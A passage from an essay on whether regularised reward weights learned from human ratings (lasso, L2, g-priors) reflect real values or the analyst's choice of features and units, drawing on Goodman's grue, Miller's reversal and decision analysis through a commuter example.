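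A program can estimate the first of these rewards exactly from a modest amount of data. If the expert visits 20 states, each with a probability of at least 0.1 per demonstration, about 60 sufficiently long demonstrations are enough to do this with 95% confidence.

But this reward mostly leads a program to repeat what the expert did. Lazzati and Metelli tested it in a 10-by-10 grid where the direction keys worked in reverse, and the resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions. If the expert had pressed "right" to reach something on the right, pressing "right" in the new grid would move the program away from it. For the commuter, the method gives 1 point for taking the bundle and 0 for taking the usual train, so it provides no separate information about time and money.

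The prior also depends on the environment. V and A depend on where actions lead and on the discount factor, and policies with equal volumes in one environment may have unequal volumes in another. A person's tastes presumably don't change when a bus route does, so this would be odd as a belief about a person. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that using different priors might seem odd, but they don't assume that the expert's reward was drawn from any of them. They use the prior as a mathematical tool for deciding what to do without further information.

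The result of giving every policy equal weight also depends on what counts as a separate policy. If the commuter can take a train or a bus, each has half of the volume, but if the analyst lists red buses and blue buses as separate actions, buses have two-thirds.

### Rules that ignore the description

In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller investigate whether any rule for drawing conclusions can avoid this kind of dependence. They study rules that start from statements about probabilities and select some of the distributions that satisfy them. Maximum entropy, for example, selects the most evenly spread of these distributions.

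In one of their examples, we know only that half of all birds fly, and we want the probability that something is a bird. If the basic terms are "bird" and "fly", there are four possible combinations. Giving each a probability of 1/4 satisfies the statement, so maximum entropy makes the probability of a bird 1/2. If the basic terms are "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three possibilities, because every flying bird is a bird. Giving each a probability of 1/3 also satisfies the statement, so the probability of a bird becomes 2/3.

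Halpern and Koller define a change of representation as a map from the events in one description to events in another. The map must preserve "or" and "not", and it must be faithful, meaning that one event implies another in the old description exactly when the corresponding events do in the new one. A rule is representation-independent if it reaches corresponding conclusions under all such maps.

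They prove that this requirement is very restrictive. If the available information consists only of certainties, such as "every flying bird is a bird", a representation-independent rule can conclude only that the probability of any event left open is between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a rule gives "colourful" a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 when nothing is known. Mapping "colourful" to "red", "blue" and "green" in turn means that each must also have probability p. But "colourful" can also map to "red, blue or green", which must then have probability p too. This is a contradiction, because an object has only one of these colours and so the probability should be 3p.

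A second theorem, about probability statements more generally, shows that no representation-independent rule can treat unrelated events as independent by default. The theorem applies to rules that work for spaces of every finite size and for combinations of spaces, and that accept simple statements such as "the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.5". It still allows some informative conclusions. Halpern and Koller construct a representation-independent rule that always infers "at least 1/3" from "at least 1/4", though the rule is not useful in practice.

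Jaeger (1998), in *Measure Selection*, describes a way to make existing rules representation-independent and works out what is lost in the conversion. Irrelevant information still has no effect on the converted version of maximum entropy, but the rule loses a property called obstinacy, which means that adding information the conclusion already satisfies does not change the conclusion.

One reply is that a good rule should depend on the description, because the choice of words carries information. Jaeger attributes this argument to Paris and Vencovská, logicians who work on maximum entropy. Halpern and Koller partly agree, since people who design a vocabulary build assumptions about the world into it. But they also imagine two agents with different sensors, before either has observed anything. They think it would be strange if the agents disagreed about the distance to a tree and changed their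 minds when they swapped sensors. Halpern and Koller conclude that a rule should be invariant under reasonable changes of description, such as splitting "colourful" into three colours, but not under all changes.

### What is possible for linear features

Their impossibility results do not carry over directly to reward features. The argument about colours relies on splitting one possibility into several, but a linear change of features leaves the options and the possible rewards the same. Linear changes are a much smaller class, and a penalty on the average squared reward is unaffected by any of them and still usually selects a single reward. Harris's theorem is the closer counterpart, and the penalty avoids it by using an additional list of options.

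Halpern and Koller also show how to get partial invariance. If a rule starts from a set of priors and updates them in the standard way, it is invariant under a change of description exactly when the priors in the two descriptions correspond. An analyst can therefore decide which changes should not matter and choose priors that correspond under those changes. For example, a rule can treat unrelated groups of terms as independent and still be invariant under changes within each group.

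Regression has a close parallel. *Block Hyper-g Priors in Bayesian Regression* (2014) divides the features into blocks, gives each its own g-prior and proves that re-expressing features within a block does not affect the conclusions. Suppose the commuter's analyst puts time in one block and money in another, with equal strength. The penalty is then proportional to

(2w₁)² + w₂²

The two terms inside the squares add up to 10, so the penalty is smallest when each is 5, which gives weights of (2.5, 5). The answer is the same in dollars, quarters or cents. Unlike the ordinary g-prior, this penalty breaks the tie without a separate reference list.

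However, mixing the blocks changes the answer. If one block contains time and the other contains the sum of time and money, the weights become about (4.17, 1.67). The analyst has to believe that time and money are separate concerns, but doesn't have to choose their units.

Even with a reference list, splitting one possibility into several can change the answer, because someone has to decide what counts as one option. If the express list includes two departures of the faster train as separate entries, and all three trips are equally likely, the answer changes from (3, 4) to about (2.73, 4.55). The analyst can avoid this by weighting each kind of trip by how often commuters face it. Travel records can supply those frequencies, but the analyst still has to choose between last year's trips and those on next year's timetable.

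## Whether regularized weights can count as findings about human values

Suppose an analyst fits a lasso to the commuter's ratings, gets the weights (5, 0), and tells the transport authority that this commuter cares about time and not about money. The authority could dismiss the zero as a product of the analyst's choice of features. It could accept the zero because commuters think in terms of time and money, which makes a sparse answer in those terms believable. Or it could ask the analyst to leave out the weights and report only results that would be the same in any basis.

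### Varying the commuter and varying the analyst

A measurement of people's values should differ between people whose values differ. Three commuters with true weights (5, 0), (4, 2) and (0, 10) all find the bundle exactly as good as the 10-point voucher, so an analyst who counts dollars and uses an L2 penalty will report (4, 2) for each of them. An analyst who counts quarters instead will report the equivalent of (1, 8) for all three. Along the direction that the data leave undetermined, the reported weights depend entirely on the analyst's choices.

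I think this is a decisive argument against treating the zero as a finding from the ratings, but it applies only to directions the ratings leave undetermined. If another commuter rated the bundle at 6 points, both analysts would correctly report weights that make the bundle worth 6.

A defender of the lasso could reply that (5, 0) is the simpler hypothesis, and that scientists generally prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Philosophers have long disputed whether simplicity depends on the language used to state the hypothesis.

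### Goodman's "grue"

In Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman defines an object as "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has therefore been grue as well. But "all emeralds are grue" implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

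Goodman thought that "grue" can't be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a time, and Norton (2004) explains why in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", an object is green if it is examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen, so "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. The two pairs of definitions have the same form, so no formal property favours one pair over the other.

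Time and money have the same symmetry with a pair of mixtures. Define

s = (φ₁ + φ₂)/√2, d = (φ₁ − φ₂)/√2

Solving for the original features gives

φ₁ = (s + d)/√2, φ₂ = (s − d)/√2

The formulas are the same in both directions. An analyst who finds s and d natural could object that "time saved" is an artificial mixture of the two, and could claim just as truthfully to have the sparser answer.

### Miller's reversal

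David Miller argued in the 1970s that even closeness to the truth depends on the choice of terms. Britton (2004), in *The Problem of Verisimilitude and Counting Partially Identical Properties*, summarizes the result as showing that rankings by closeness to the truth are relative to language and therefore not objective. Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, works through a numerical version of the argument that Karl Popper published in 1979 and credited to Miller.

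Popper's example uses four abstract quantities, x, y, p and q, where p = y − 2x and q = 2y − 3x. We can read these as rewards. If x is the value of saving ten minutes and y is the value of saving a dollar, then p is the value of a trip that takes twenty minutes longer and costs a dollar less, and q is the value of one that takes thirty minutes longer and costs two dollars less. The table gives Popper's numbers with these labels.

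| | Save 10 minutes | Save $1 | 20 minutes slower, $1 cheaper | 30 minutes slower, $2 cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Learned reward A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Learned reward B | 0.15 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2 |

Reward A is closer to the true weights in both of the first two columns, which show the weights on time and money. Reward B is closer in both of the last two, which show the weights in another basis with the same span (its features are −2φ₁ − 3φ₂ and φ₁ + 2φ₂). An experiment that scores methods by how close their weights are to the true ones can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods when the basis changes.

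Miller concluded that no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Eyre disagrees, because scientists account for the uncertainty in both when they compare a prediction with a measurement. If the errors in x and y have a covariance matrix C, the errors in p and q have the covariance matrix MCMᵀ, where M is the matrix that converts x and y into p and q. A distance that divides by the covariance is therefore the same for either pair. If the errors in x and y are independent and equally large, theory B's squared distance from the truth is 7.3 times theory A's.

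The answer still depends on where the errors come from. If p and q were the quantities with independent and equally large errors, A would be about 23 times as far away as B. Eyre argues that this is a factual question about the measurements, and that scientists often know the answer well enough. That seems right for physics, and for a commuter's weights in directions that the ratings cover. In a direction that the ratings don't determine, though, the uncertainty is infinite. Differences in that direction then add nothing to the distance, so the distance between (5, 0) and (0, 10) is zero.

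### Counting adjustable weights

Model selection offers another reply to Goodman. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) scores a family of hypotheses by how well its best member fits the data, minus a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The penalty is there because a family with more parameters can fit more of the noise, so its best member tends to do worse on new data than its fit to the old data suggests. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used this result in 1994 to explain why simplicity matters in science.

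*The Problem of Model Selection and Scientific Realism* (Larski, 2012) recounts the dispute that followed. Scott De Vito objected that the number of parameters is a convention. In ordinary English, the grue hypothesis seems to have an extra parameter, the time t, but in the language of grue and bleen the green hypothesis has it instead. Forster replied in 1999 that neither hypothesis has an adjustable parameter. A parameter is adjustable only if changing it picks out a different member of the family, and here each family has only one member. AIC therefore gives the two hypotheses the same score. Forster accepted that AIC can't solve Goodman's riddle, and concluded that it doesn't apply to every problem of this kind.

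De Vito also argued that a change of coordinates can turn a family of parabolas into a family of straight lines. Forster answered that the transformed families are not equivalent to the old ones, because the change does not match each parabola with a single new curve. Under a one-to-one change of description, a family that lies inside another still lies inside it, so it can't become the more complex of the two.

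Forster's reply works well for linear rewards. The family "time only" contains every reward of the form w₁φ₁. Re-expressing the features may tilt this family away from the axes, but it still has one adjustable weight and is still part of the two-weight family of all mixtures of time and money. If the commuter rates trips in which time and money vary separately, AIC can compare the two families, with the same result whether the features are expressed in dollars, quarters, or sums and differences.

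But AIC doesn't justify the zero in (5, 0). "Time only", "money only" and "sum only" each have one adjustable weight and fit the bundle's rating exactly, so they get the same AIC score. The lasso returns one of them because of the units and the list of features, neither of which affects that score.

A family with a single member, 6φ₁ − 2φ₂, would beat all three, because it fits the rating exactly and has no adjustable weights. Philosophers call this the subfamily problem. Larski's solution is to choose the candidate families from background knowledge, before looking at the data, and to count any parameter that was adjustable at some stage. This is also sensible advice for choosing features, and it rules out the bases built around the answer in earlier proofs. It doesn't help when two analysts both chose their features in advance and in good faith.

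A Bayesian alternative is minimum message length, which selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined encoding of the hypothesis and the data. *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* defends it against Forster's criticisms of Bayesian methods and notes that it is invariant under one-to-one changes of parameters. But the length of the encoding depends on a prior. If a commuter has rated only the bundle, the choice between time and money still has to come from that prior.

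### Facts outside the ratings

The main objection to dismissing the zero weight is that the same argument would dismiss almost everything people learn from experience. "Green" and "grue" (green if examined before now, blue otherwise) fit every emerald examined so far equally well. Yet it would be silly to treat the greenness of the next emerald as a fact about our vocabulary.

The argument leaves out the kind of facts Norton uses to answer Goodman. Green and grue are symmetric only if we consider their definitions in isolation, and ordinarily other facts break the symmetry. The green of an emerald comes from traces of chromium or vanadium, for example, and chemists have no reason to expect these elements to affect light differently after t. A defender of grue could redefine the terms of chemistry too, and then those of physics. But Norton argues that once every term in science has a matching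 replacement, we may just have two notations for the same facts. If some factual difference remained, nobody could express it, so we shouldn't expect a theory of induction to detect it.

Norton compares this to the gravitational potential in Newtonian physics. Adding the same number to the potential everywhere does not change how anything moves, so physicists treat both potentials as descriptions of the same field.

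The distinction is useful for reward weights. A reward of 4 points per block and 2 points per dollar is the same as one of 4 points per block and 0.5 points per quarter. These are two notations for the same tastes, so it makes no sense to ask which is correct. The weights (4, 2) and (1, 8), both in points per block and per dollar, describe different tastes that would lead to different choices about a slower, cheaper trip. There is a fact about which pair is right, but the rating of the bundle doesn't reveal it, so an analyst who wants to defend the zero needs other evidence.

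### Weights that people state directly

What people say about their own priorities is one possible source of evidence about their values. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options such as job offers or building sites, often ask them for weights directly. These analysts have faced versions of the same two problems, units and duplicated features.

In the usual method, the analyst scores each option on each attribute, from 0 for the worst level on the list to 1 for the best. An option's total value is the weighted sum of its scores. The weight on an attribute is therefore the value of moving from its worst level to its best, so it depends on how far apart those levels are. The table shows this for a commuter whose tastes stay fixed at 4 points per ten-minute block and 2 points per dollar.

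| Largest difference between trips | Value of the full range of time | Value of the full range of money | Weights, scaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes and $1 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| 20 minutes and $10 | 8 | 20 | 0.29 and 0.71 |

Time appears four times as important as money on the first list and less than half as important on the second. If someone asks "How important is money to you, from 0 to 100?", the commuter has to guess which range the question is about, and the analyst can't know what the answer means.

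Swing weighting asks people to compare attributes over their stated ranges. The analyst describes an imaginary option that has the worst level of every attribute and asks which attribute the person would most like to "swing" to its best level. That swing gets 100 points, and the person rates the other swings relative to it. On the second list, the commuter would give 100 to saving ten dollars and 40 to saving twenty minutes. Dividing by the ranges gives 10 per dollar and 20 per ten-minute block, so a block is worth two dollars. On the first list, the commuter would give 100 to saving twenty minutes and 25 to saving a dollar. That gives 50 per block and 25 per dollar, so a block is still worth two dollars even though the weights have changed.

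Duplication is harder to fix. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt reported in 1988 that dividing an attribute into parts raises the total weight people give it. If people were consistent, the weights of the parts would add up to the weight of the whole. Suppose trips differ by up to twenty minutes and four dollars, so time and money should each get a weight of 0.5. If the analyst splits money into two dollars of fares and two dollars of parking, each part should get 0.25. If a commuter instead gives 0.4 to time and 0.3 to each part, money's total rises to 0.6, and the implied value of a ten-minute block falls from $2 to $1.33.

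An L2 penalty on standardized features has the same tendency, but its effect fades as the ratings cover more directions. A splitting bias is in the answers themselves, so collecting more answers to the same questions only measures the biased weights more precisely. Asking people for weights can supply facts that the ratings lack, but the answers can also depend on the analyst's list of attributes. Questions about specific trades, such as ten minutes for two dollars, are less prone to this problem because the person never has to assign weights to a list.

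### Features that match what people act on

The case for accepting a zero weight as a finding is strongest when the features are separate considerations that a person can attend to or ignore. Some commuters never look at fares, perhaps because an employer pays. For them, a zero weight on money means that changing the fare alone would not change their choices. If many commuters are like this, zero weights are common when the features are time and money, and an L1 penalty on those weights reflects a real regularity. The penalty also reduces the amount of data needed, as Ng proved for sparse rewards.

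Shi and Knox give the most explicit recent procedure for choosing such features. A designer lists the objectives of a task, asks why each one matters, and then asks the same about each answer. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both lead to "minimize time", while "avoid tolls" and "take fuel efficient routes" lead to "minimize cost". The designer then picks measurable variables for each of these fundamental objectives. The idea comes from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who advised people to work out what they value before considering the alternatives.

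This step removes some arbitrary duplication. A list with separate features for tolls and fuel would count money twice, and the procedure merges them because they matter for the same reason. The step also gives other people specific reasons to dispute. For example, if a commuter avoids traffic because it is stressful, even when it causes no delay, then "minimize time" misses part of the reason.

The next step removes causally redundant variables. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to each effect and scores every variable by how burdensome it is to include, for example by the effort needed to measure it. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. Shi and Knox show that finding the selection with the lowest total score that covers every variable of interest is equivalent to a standard network-flow problem,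 which a computer can solve quickly.

This can undo the first step by replacing the ends that people value for their own sake with whatever causes are easiest to measure. Suppose that each extra kilometre adds two minutes and 50 cents to a trip, and each traffic jam adds ten minutes and 10 cents. If distance and jams are easier to measure than duration and cost, the procedure selects them. A commuter who cares only about time, and loses 5 points for every ten minutes, now has a weight of −1 per kilometre and −5 per jam. The reward is the same, but it is no longer sparse. An analyst should convert the weights back to the fundamental objectives before interpreting them.

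In this example, the causes determine the effects exactly and linearly. If jams affected duration in a more complicated way, or if some causes were missing from the graph, the selected variables might not be able to express the original reward. Shi and Knox assume someone can work out the causal links, and they present no experiments, so it is hard to say how often two designers would end up with the same features.

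Their last step needs no penalty. It starts with every non-negative weight vector up to a fixed size. The person then compares invented options, with each question chosen so that the answer rules out a large part of the remaining weight vectors. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The step outputs all the weight vectors that fit the answers.

Such questions would quickly narrow the commuter's possible weights. If neither weight is negative, a ten-minute block is worth between 0 and 5 points. The analyst can first ask about a trip that is ten minutes longer and 50 cents cheaper, which is worthwhile only if a block is worth less than 2.5 points. If the commuter declines, asking about a trip that is ten minutes longer and $1.50 cheaper splits the remaining range at 3.75 points. Five such questions reduce the range to about 0.16 points. Shi and Knox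 emphasize that the answers can never conflict, because each question concerns only the weights that remain. A mistaken answer can therefore rule out the true weights without causing a later contradiction, so a careful analyst would repeat some questions.

### Choosing among feature sets with data

An analyst could instead use the data to choose the features. In *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, Qu, He and colleagues (2023) start with several candidate feature sets. For each set, they find the weights that best explain the expert's behaviour, then add a penalty for the set's complexity to the fitting error. They keep the set with the lowest total.

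Their measure of misfit uses the fact that small changes to an optimal policy don't change its expected reward to a first approximation. If the expert is optimal, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters should be zero, so a reward that gives a large gradient explains the behaviour badly. The complexity term comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match random plus and minus signs. For linear rewards, Qu and colleagues derive a bound proportional to

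(Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_q) / √M

where Φₚ is the largest size of feature p in the data and M is the number of demonstrations. As M grows, the penalty shrinks and the method can justify a richer set.

They tested this on a standard control problem in which the true reward depends on the squares of the state and the action. The five candidate feature sets were nested. The smallest contained only the state and action, the third added both squares, and the fourth and fifth added cubes. With 1,000 demonstrations, the misfit fell until the third set and then changed little, while the penalty kept rising. Over 50 trials, the third set had the lowest average total of misfit and penalty, and the two smaller sets had the lowest total only occasionally.

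This is good evidence that data can show when a feature set is too small. The sets had different spans, though, so some of them could not express the true reward. Data can't separate feature sets with the same span in this way, and the complexity term then depends on units. For the commuter's bundle, the sizes add up to 3 with time and dollars, 6 with time and quarters, and 4 with the sum and the difference. Qu and colleagues also require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. With that rule, dividing every feature by ten makes both the gradient and the complexity term ten times smaller, so a set can win just because the analyst measured it in larger units. (Listing money twice raises the total from 3 to 4, so at least this method discourages duplicates.)

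### What could favour a basis

Other people's choices could provide better evidence. Suppose that fares and timetables have changed at different times on a line used by 100 commuters. If 60 of them never respond to fares, and hardly any treat ten minutes and a dollar as equal, an analyst has good reason to expect zero weights when the features are time and money rather than their sum and difference. Whether a commuter responds to fares is a fact about behaviour, so it doesn't depend on which features the analyst uses.

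Evidence about how people decide would also help. If the commuter never opens the fares page in a travel app, a zero weight on money becomes more plausible, although regular travellers may already know the fares. People's own explanations are also some evidence, such as the annotators' reasons that Movva and colleagues compared with their autoencoder's features.

The main objection to relying on a privileged basis is that choosing the right features doesn't determine their units. Time and money may be exactly what commuters consider, but switching from dollars to quarters still makes the lasso set the weight on time to zero instead of the weight on money. Nothing about how commuters think makes the dollar the natural unit for a penalty. Evidence that people think in terms of certain features therefore supports the claim that some weight is probably zero, but doesn't show which one.

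Evidence strong enough to settle that question would usually make the penalty unnecessary. In the example with 100 commuters, the analyst could say that a new commuter from the same group has about a 60% chance of ignoring fares. The lasso would instead give fares a weight of zero for all 100, including the 40 who care about money.

### Reporting what every basis agrees on

The most cautious policy is to report only results that don't depend on the basis. For the commuter, the analyst can report that saving twenty minutes and one dollar together is worth 10 points, and that multiples of this bundle are worth proportionally more, so saving forty minutes and two dollars would be worth 20.

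For any other trip with features x, the analyst can calculate the range of w·x across all the weights that fit the data. If x is a mixture of the options the commuter has rated, the range is a single value. Otherwise, the range may be unbounded until the analyst adds a restriction, such as requiring that neither weight be negative. Under that restriction, a trip that saves ten minutes and one dollar is worth 10 − w₁, which lies between 5 and 10 points. The analyst can therefore conclude, without knowing either weight, that this trip is at least half as good as the bundle. With noisy ratings, the calculation should include every weight vector whose misfit is close enough to the lowest.

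The report should include trade-off rates only when the data limit them. Here the commuter's value of time could be anything from zero dollars an hour (if w₁ = 0) to an unlimited amount (if w₂ = 0). This range is less satisfying than a weight of exactly 5, but it shows the transport authority that asking about fares would be worthwhile.

A range can be too wide to guide a decision. A program that books tickets has to choose when a slower, cheaper train appears, and a range of −5 to +10 points doesn't settle whether to book it. The program can ask the commuter, choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss, or act on a prior. I would use a prior to make the booking in many such cases, provided that the analyst describes it as an assumption and doesn't publish it as a discovery about the commuter.

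Even the cautious policy depends on the analyst's choices about which rewards are in the span and whether to allow negative weights. Halpern and Koller's theorem suggests that a rule unaffected by any change of description would support very few conclusions. But the analyst can state these choices as claims about commuters, such as "nobody minds saving money", which others can dispute without knowing how the features were coded.

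### Checking a claim that people value X more than Y

The same ideas give a practical check for claims such as "commuters value time more than money".

A claim that time is worth more than money needs units before it can be true or false, because "time" and "money" have no fixed amounts. With units, it might become "ten minutes is worth more than a dollar", which means that w₁ − w₂ is positive. A claim about a score with a movable zero, like note quality in Community Notes, also needs to specify whose viewpoint counts as zero.

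An analyst can test a claim about values by refitting the model in several reasonable bases, chosen before seeing any results, and converting all the weights back to the same units to compare them. The bases should include other common units, a version that splits or merges an attribute, and any mixtures that people in the field use. For the commuter, under either penalty, ten minutes outweighs a dollar when the analyst counts dollars, but a dollar outweighs ten minutes when the analyst counts quarters. The penalized weights therefore don't support a claim about which the commuter values more. Agreement between the bases would have been weaker evidence for such a claim than this disagreement is against it, because the chosen bases might all favour time, as dollars, five-dollar bills and ten-dollar bills do here.

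The next step is to check whether the data determine the answer. The claim has the form c·w > 0, where c is the features of X minus those of Y, here (1, −1). The data determine c·w only if c·d is zero for every undetermined direction d. For the commuter, d is (1, −2), so c·d is 1 + 2 = 3, and the rating of the bundle doesn't determine whether the claim is true. Even if neither weight is negative, w₁ − w₂ could be anywhere from −10 to 5.

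Passing this test isn't enough if the data contain little information about c·w. When the commuter also rated an option with two blocks and $1.10 saved, the two ratings determined both weights and gave w₁ − w₂ = 2. But if each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the standard error of that estimate is about 6.5. The analyst should report the standard error from an unpenalized fit, since a penalty can make an estimate look stable without adding information about the person.

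Finally, researchers should test the claim on choices where the candidate rewards rank the options differently. For example, (5, 0) and (0, 10) differ on whether to prefer a trip that takes ten minutes longer and costs a dollar less, so one honest answer would rule out one of them. Actual choices are better than ratings of importance, which are vulnerable to splitting bias, and the amounts should be ones the person might really face.

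Suppose the commuter turns down the slower trip when it is $1.50 cheaper but takes it when it is $3.50 cheaper. Ten minutes is then worth between $1.50 and $3.50 to this commuter, or $9 to $21 an hour. The original claim was right, and the analyst can now defend it without mentioning a penalty or a list of features.

To make a claim about people in general, the analyst has to run the same test on a sample of them. The analyst shouldn't average their weights, because each person's points may be on a different scale. For this commuter, 10 points is the value of a coffee voucher, which might be worth much less to somebody who doesn't drink coffee. Trade-off rates don't depend on the scale. If 70 out of 100 randomly chosen commuters refuse to spend ten extra minutes to save a dollar, the analyst can report that about 70% of commuters value ten minutes more than a dollar, with the usual margin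 for sampling error.
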